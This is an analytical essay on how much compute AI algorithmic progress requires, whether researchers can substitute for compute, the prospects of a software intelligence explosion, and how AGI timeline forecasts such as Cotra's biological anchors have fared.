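Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the cost of individual discoveries. Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for all the models trained in its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. These are some of the results:

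| Innovation | Year | Compute for published experiments | Speed of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces | 2015 | 9×10^18 FLOP | 2×10^13 FLOP/s |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 FLOP | 8×10^13 FLOP/s |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 5×10^16 FLOP/s |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6×10^20 FLOP | 3×10^15 FLOP/s |
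| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 10^23 FLOP | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 4×10^23 FLOP | Not known |

Half of the 36 innovations used less than 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Nine used almost no compute. Most of these nine reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so researchers only had to check that it ran faster. Such a check can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, one method of dividing a model among chips needed hardware as fast as about 480 Nvidia H100s.

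Barnett then asked what would have happened if a government had limited researchers' compute. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, these figures cover a decade in which experiments grew quickly. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. All eight innovations from 2024 used at least 2.7×10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6×10^22. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Researchers may have run bigger experiments because they could, so the original papers don't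 show the minimum compute needed.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains in language models to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about twice as much compute as training OpenAI's first GPT model. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer experiments, because the researchers had to find out how models behave as they grow. A strict cap on compute could have prevented the discovery of Chinchilla scaling while still allowing that of the Transformer, which was more valuable.

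### What laboratories spend on experiments

A discovery takes more compute than the published experiments show. Papers usually leave out failed ideas, and Barnett didn't count the earlier research behind each innovation or most of the later tests in larger models. Barnett also had to leave out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

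| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, while the figure for OpenAI relies on press reports and an assumption about how the company spreads its research costs over time. Experiments account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

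If an H100 cost $2 an hour and averaged 15% of its top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final training runs would have bought roughly 10^27 FLOP. The published experiments for all 36 of Barnett's innovations add up to only 1.5×10^24, hundreds of times less. Much of OpenAI's spending had other purposes, but the comparison suggests that unpublished experiments could use a very large amount of compute. That amount has probably grown since, because OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

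Barnett's result still counts against a strong form of Legg's claim, that new algorithms can be found only with the largest computers. Even if every innovation took a thousand times as much compute as published, half would have needed less than 10^24 FLOP each, a thousandth of the largest known run. The result is compatible with a weaker form of the claim, that some algorithms need more compute than early computers could practically provide. A computer that performs 10^9 FLOP per second, about as fast as the best supercomputers of the mid-1980s, would have taken more than a thousand years to run the published experiments for the Transformer.

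### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Companies clearly value experiments, but their budgets don't show how well they would manage with fewer. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula:

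research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute used for research, L is researchers' labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for research to keep growing without more compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

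For example, suppose compute and labour have equal weight, both start at 1, and compute then stays fixed while the number of researchers grows.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Because the two inputs have equal weight here, the same numbers apply if compute grows while the number of researchers stays fixed. If progress is proportional to research effort, the column for a tenfold increase also gives k, the saving in effort from ten times the compute. So when σ is low, compute is a bottleneck, but adding only compute doesn't help much, because researchers soon become the bottleneck. Extra compute would help more in a company that already had too many researchers for its computers.

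Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have bought far more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2.58 implies about six times as much compute per employee, while a σ of 0.5 implies only 1.4 times as much.

The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring compute in FLOP gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. Measuring it as the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless they could also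 run more large experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of a FLOP fell while models grew. A fixed-size experiment became cheaper, but the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of each company's training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would stay the same. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. One alternative calculation gave a σ of 0.89, just on the other side of the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and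 Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

Barnett's data suggest that the truth lies between the two versions. If useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest models, the compute behind each innovation should have grown about as fast as the largest training runs, roughly fivefold a year. It grew only half as fast. But the compute used in the later tests that Barnett left out may have grown faster.

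Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the value of compute. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on compute is worth as much as the last dollar it spends on researchers. The share of its budget spent on compute then equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If the other two thirds went to compute, and this share stayed the same as compute grew, ten times the compute would produce about 4.6 times the research effort (10^(2/3)).

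This happens to be close to the k of about 5 from AutoML-Zero, but the estimate assumes that companies judge the value of compute correctly, and the budget includes final training runs as well as experiments. An experiment would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give randomly chosen teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

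### Whether software could keep improving on fixed hardware

Forethought considers what would happen if AI systems became able to do all AI research and the supply of hardware then stopped growing. Better software would let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, and those systems would improve the software further. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Extra hardware would matter much less than Legg's argument suggests, at least from that point on.

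Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Forethought's example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it first.

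Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency or ability when total research to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Past data give an r of about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and about 0.8 for chess. After allowing for improvements these figures miss, Forethought put its best guess for r between 1 and 4.

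The main objection is that researchers made those gains while their supply of compute was growing. Without more compute for experiments, the same number of researchers might have found far less. Forethought accepts that this matters and lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either slow down or speed up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes about 30% less time.

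Forethought also suggests ways around a shortage of compute. With more efficient software, experiments need less compute. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that kind. AI researchers could also plan tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and work on methods that need little training, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. They could learn more from small tests too, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

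These savings help only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that now need less compute. If they always have to test ideas near the largest scale their hardware allows, more efficient software doesn't let them run more tests. A data centre that can complete ten such runs a year will still complete ten, although each will produce a better model. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, explosive progress requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

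Algorithms whose benefits grow with scale add a further doubt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until T grows. But the paper also points out that researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because their compute was growing. With fixed hardware, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the current scale.

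Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period when the company's best models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. They expect the figure to rise as models improve.

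Their calculation doesn't settle whether experiment compute will become a bottleneck. Neither does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but deliberately leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

### AI systems as research workers

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki regards GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the automated research intern he had wanted. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is OpenAI's first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

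The models are better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Models also generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make code or a training process more efficient, but they often failed at complex debugging.

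The evidence on AI-generated research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI systems' judgement about which ideas to pursue and in how they carried ideas out.

Poor research taste or execution would hold back the search for AGI algorithms. If a thousand AI researchers kept returning to the same ideas, they would test far fewer than a thousand different candidates. If they stuck with their first attempts, they wouldn't use the results of one experiment to choose the next, so the search would be less well guided. Even good ideas need testing, and finding out whether a new learning algorithm works in a large model can take a lot of compute.

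Companies may therefore need much more compute to test the ideas of AI systems that do research than to run those systems. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 5% to 10% to run the AI systems doing the research.

As AI systems take over research, compute is used to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, ten times as much of both inputs produces ten times the research effort, whatever the value of σ. Progress would increase less than tenfold if researchers working in parallel duplicated each other's work. For example, if progress grew only with the square root of effort, it would increase 3.2-fold. But a system that could do all AI research would already be close to AGI. Until such a system exists, people have to do the remaining work, and their labor can still limit the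 search even when compute grows.

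## Putting search difficulty into a forecast of when AGI arrives

Forecasters usually assume AGI requires a certain amount of compute and estimate when developers will have that much. Suppose the amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between today's largest training run and the evolution anchor. If compute and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, AGI has about an 8% chance of arriving in any given year. That figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the best-known forecast was badly wrong about that rate. It also depends on how much compute AGI needs, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI.

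### A forecast in four steps

1. Choose a probability distribution for the compute that AGI would need with today's algorithms. The even spread from 10^27 FLOP to the evolution anchor of 10^41 gives each of the 14 orders of magnitude a 7.1% chance.
2. Project the compute available. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude.
3. Subtract algorithmic progress. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, the requirement falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.
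4. Read off the probability. Developers close the gap by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders a year, so the chance of AGI in a given year is 1.18/14, or 8.4%.

Effective compute, which counts both kinds of improvement, grows fifteenfold a year in this forecast. By the end of 2030 it would be about 50,000 times today's level, enough to cover 4.7 of the 14 orders of magnitude. The chance that AGI has arrived by then is 34%, and it reaches 50% in late 2032.

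Each year without AGI rules out the bottom of the range, and its probability is spread over the rest. If 2027 passes without AGI, the chance for 2028 rises from 8.4% to 9.2%.

The even spread represents ignorance, so a forecaster with more evidence should change it. Someone who thinks language models are already close to AGI might put half the probability in the first four orders of magnitude, which gives about 15% a year for the next three years. The even spread also makes AGI certain by the end of 2038, so some probability should go above the anchor. Cotra put 10% there, though for 2020 algorithms. Doing the same here lowers the even spread's yearly figure to 7.6%.

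The two ends of the range aren't quite comparable, because the lower end is the compute for one training run and the upper end is the compute for a whole search. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, so a developer's total may be nearer 10^28 FLOP. Starting from that total raises the yearly chance only to 9%. Step 3 is more doubtful at the top of the range, because a way to train language models with less compute doesn't reduce the compute needed to simulate a billion years of worm evolution.

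### Slower compute and a higher ceiling

Fivefold growth can't continue for long. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow 3.8-fold a year to make up the rest. A developer that spent $1 billion on a training run this year would spend more than $3 trillion on one in 2032, about a tenth of what the US economy produces. Growth will therefore probably slow before the example reaches its halfway point. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a more sustainable pace.

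The table shows the yearly chance of AGI and the year in which the cumulative chance passes 50%. The upper end of the range varies across the columns by ten orders of magnitude in each direction.

| Growth per year | Upper end 10^31 | Upper end 10^41 | Upper end 10^51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 29%, 2028 | 8.4%, 2032 | 4.9%, 2037 |
| Compute 2.5 times, algorithms 3 times | 22%, 2029 | 6.3%, 2034 | 3.6%, 2040 |
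| Compute 2.5 times, algorithms 1.9 times | 17%, 2029 | 4.8%, 2037 | 2.8%, 2044 |

Raising the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude cuts the yearly chance by about 40%, while lowering it by the same amount makes the chance three and a half times as high. Evidence that AGI needs much less compute than evolution used would therefore change a forecast far more than evidence that evolution was lucky.

A slowdown in compute lowers the yearly chance of AGI arriving by a quarter if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and by more than 40% if their improvement slows too. Legg's claim matters to the forecast because the more compute helps people find algorithms, the more a forecaster should expect the larger drop.

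### Counting the same progress twice

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck. They forecast the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from the research organization METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system can complete with 50% reliability, and it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Ability in their model depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to a standard formula from the economics of ideas:

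rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves that of A. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.48/0.70, or about 0.68.

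Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

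As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. The time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute on a logarithmic scale, over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it doesn't test the more contested assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. If researchers' labour also matters and keeps growing, algorithmic progress will slow less than compute growth does, and the right figure lies somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. AI systems that did much of the research could further weaken the link between experiment compute and algorithmic progress.

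The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from years in which experiment compute was growing quickly, so it already includes whatever compute contributed to the search. A forecaster who adds a further twofold gain each year because "more compute makes algorithms easier to find" counts Legg's first effect twice, which raises the yearly chance from 8.4% to 10.6%. The opposite mistake is to keep the threefold rate in a scenario where compute stops growing, which ignores whatever the growth in compute contributed to that rate.

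Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, avoids both mistakes by making software progress depend on investment in research. But Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces all algorithmic progress to one number and leaves out how the value of an improvement varies with scale. In language models, the largest measured gains were the ones that grew with scale.

### How four forecasts treated the search

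For ten years, Legg had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced that single date with a distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and the 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. The mean was later than the most likely year because he gave some probability to the 2030s.

Legg based these dates on several considerations rather than calculating them from a compute requirement. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^20 FLOP per second before 2030 and thought that this would be plenty. The main uncertainty was the cortex, which seemed to be the hardest part of the brain to understand. Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the cortex's job in an AGI. He also considered that compute helps the search for algorithms, but he didn't estimate how much.

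In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar expertise, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample. Two years later he gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, which allows for a much longer wait. The peak year has now passed without a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the original range doesn't end for another ten years.

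Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* followed the four steps above in far more detail. It started from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. To estimate the training compute required, Cotra took a weighted average of several anchors. For the central ones, Cotra started with the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need to learn tasks lasting from seconds up to years. Cotra then projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of about 2050.

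Cotra relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown to estimate algorithmic progress. They found that by 2019 a network could match a 2012 image-recognition system with 44 times less training compute, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. In the forecast, this rate depended only on time, so extra compute didn't speed it up. Cotra also allowed for a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run feasible, but treated it separately from steady progress.

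Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added AI systems that help with AI research, and more compute can run more of them. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this addition moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives experiments a more explicit role in its current model. The number of experiments a company can run depends on its experiment compute and its coding labour, which AI systems increasingly supply. How much each experiment improves the algorithms depends on research taste, the group's term for researchers' judgement about which experiments to choose. Taste corresponds to guidance, g, in the formula (C / c) × d × g. The model uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would be enough to automate coding.

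| Forecast | What improves the algorithms | What extra compute does for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Ideas from neuroscience and machine learning | Helps by an unstated amount |
| Cotra, 2020 | The passing of time | Nothing, except under the evolution anchor |
| Davidson, 2023 | Human and AI researchers | Allows more AI researchers |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Experiments | Sets the pace by itself |
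| AI Futures Project, current model | Experiments and research taste | Allows more experiments and more AI researchers |

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological figures

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was unsound. He said the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. He argued that the brain's computing power doesn't supply the missing information, because engineers will use computation in a completely different way. He compared using it to forecasting AGI from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, which nobody would do.

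Yudkowsky used Moravec as a cautionary example. Moravec's 1988 book estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median forecast put AGI 30 years after her report, and that forecasters had been saying AGI was 30 years away for decades.

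Yudkowsky proposed a test of Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve that slowly, a network built with the methods of 2017, before the Transformer, should need only about twice GPT-2's compute to match it. He found this absurd. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold gap between LSTMs and modern Transformers at the scale of 2017, which supports his view.

Some defenders of Cotra replied that the report contained most of what Yudkowsky asked for, including a term for algorithmic progress and a wide spread of possible requirements, and that its anchors were reference points rather than predictions of how engineers would build AGI. Others said that estimating one unknown quantity is useful even when a second remains, just as knowing the length of a journey helps a driver who is unsure of the speed. They also disputed the history, arguing that Moravec's book expected human-like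 machines several decades after 1988, when such hardware would be cheap, and that on this reading he did better than most people of his time. The most substantial reply was that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters who want to extrapolate a trend should start with compute.

Yudkowsky is right that a biological figure can't fix a date by itself. In the worked example, the anchor only sets the upper limit of a range, and most of the forecast comes from the shape of the distribution and the rate of progress. He also suggested a better approach, though without much enthusiasm, which replaces the single anchor with two: the computation needed to repeat evolution, for people who know nothing about minds, and one brain's worth of computation, for people who know everything. As knowledge grows, the requirement moves from the first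 figure towards the second. He thought the invention of gradient descent had already moved it by ten orders of magnitude. A forecaster who agrees should use the left-hand column of the table, or something close to it, instead of the middle one.

### Why a late AGI could bring a faster transition

Whether compute or knowledge is the bottleneck also affects what happens after AGI arrives. Shulman and Sandberg made this argument in 2010, and Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* gives the steps. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AGI will need nearly all the computing power that a large project can afford. Its owners won't be able to run many copies, and its influence can grow only as fast as they get more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough to run an AGI. When someone finds the missing idea, this spare hardware,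 called a "hardware overhang", will be available to run many copies of the AGI, or faster and larger versions.

Suppose the idea for AGI comes ten years after the hardware is sufficient, and hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. A project that could have run one copy of the AGI at the start of that period can run nearly 10,000 at the end. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect AGI to arrive late and change the world abruptly, and that a forecast of a late but gradual transition is hard to defend. An abrupt transition would leave little time to make the systems safe and would give companies and governments strong reasons to cut corners in order to be first.

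Both of Legg's effects make a large overhang less likely. If spare hardware helps people find the algorithm, they will find it sooner, leaving less time for hardware to accumulate. If the first workable design is inefficient, it will use much of the hardware that would otherwise have been spare. So the larger k is, the closer we are to Shulman and Sandberg's early, gradual case, at least until researchers make that first design more efficient.

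Machine learning systems now take far more computation to train than to run, which also changes one of the argument's assumptions. In 2010 it was natural to think that running an AGI would take most of the computation. A cluster that performs 10^27 FLOP in 100 days runs at about 10^20 FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished system needed 10^15 FLOP per second, the cluster could run 100,000 copies as soon as training ended. So even if the hardware were only just powerful enough to train an AGI, it could run many copies from the start.

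A smaller overhang existed before ChatGPT. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) reports that factories were then making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. As the title suggests, the spare capacity has given way to a shortage, which we would expect if hardware is now the tighter limit.

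### How the forecasts have done

Alexander's review of Cotra's report is mostly admiring. Cotra expected AI to improve through ever larger amounts of compute when many critics didn't, and roughly foresaw the rise in spending on data centres. But Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The analyst John Crox found that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. With the measured figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

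More recent forecasts about nearer events were also too slow. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

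In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

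Some groups could forecast AI progress well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a survey covering 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were less accurate on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The larger errors came when progress sped up and people had to predict how long the faster pace would last.

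*AI 2027* was one of the few forecasts that predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but its accuracy depends on the comparison. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that time horizons at 80% reliability were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

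### Which input was wrong

Cotra's forecast underestimated growth in both algorithms and compute. It had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, while the measured improvement was threefold. Dividing these rates out of the totals leaves compute growing 2.8-fold a year in the forecast and 3.6-fold in the measurements. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall and compute for the rest. If we instead use the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI now reports, compute's share rises to about two fifths.

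Alexander attributes the mistake about algorithms to the choice of task. By 2019, matching a 2012 image-recognition system was easy and researchers had already found the best improvements, while the most advanced systems still had a lot to gain. If we credit compute with the gains that appear only at large scale, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress looks more accurate, and the assumed benefit of compute looks less accurate. The forecast of effective compute was too low either way.

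An error in the growth rate matters so much because it compounds every year. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude. If growth is 3.6-fold a year from 2020, developers would cover that distance by about 2042, and if it is 10.7-fold, by about 2032. At the faster rate, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year.

The blogger Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, although the results depended heavily on it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the report was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of distributions. The report gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasts now typically predict.

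In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, a reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left little room for adjustment. The reader answered that Cotra's later update, which moved the median to 2040, changed about five inputs, none of them simply the rate of algorithmic progress. There is no good way to test the reader's suspicion, but it is a reason to publish the inputs before working out the date.

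Since 2020, growth in compute and better algorithms have taken developers from 10^23 FLOP to the equivalent of roughly 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AGI hasn't appeared, so a compute requirement below that level now looks unlikely, at least for the methods people have tried, but higher requirements remain possible. Alexander says that 2030 matches current expectations, but he is comparing a corrected model with other people's opinions, which could share the model's mistakes.

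Todd's errors, by contrast, were about how quickly ability grows and how it shows up in test scores, so they aren't evidence of how much compute AGI needs. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

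### What the forecasts of November 2026 imply

We can use the worked example to work out what other people's forecast dates would require. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

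Effective compute is growing fifteenfold a year, so it will rise by 2.4 orders of magnitude by the end of 2028. The even spread puts the chance of AGI by then at 17%, close to Erdil's figure. To agree with Kokotajlo, a forecaster would have to put more than half the probability below about 2×10^29 FLOP, a couple of hundred times the largest run so far.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That date implies a requirement of about 10^36 FLOP if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow down as in the bottom row of the earlier table, and a requirement above the evolution anchor if neither slows down. A forecaster can therefore arrive at a late date by expecting a slowdown or by thinking AGI is very hard. Full automation also includes physical work, which AGI as defined here does not.

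In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, says he expects superintelligence by 2030. For the previous year and a half, he had argued that models were less useful because they learned poorly on the job. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. At the growth rates in the example, a median at the end of 2030 implies a requirement of about 5×10^31 FLOP. If AI systems doing research speed up algorithmic progress before then, as Patel expects, the requirement could be higher for the same date.
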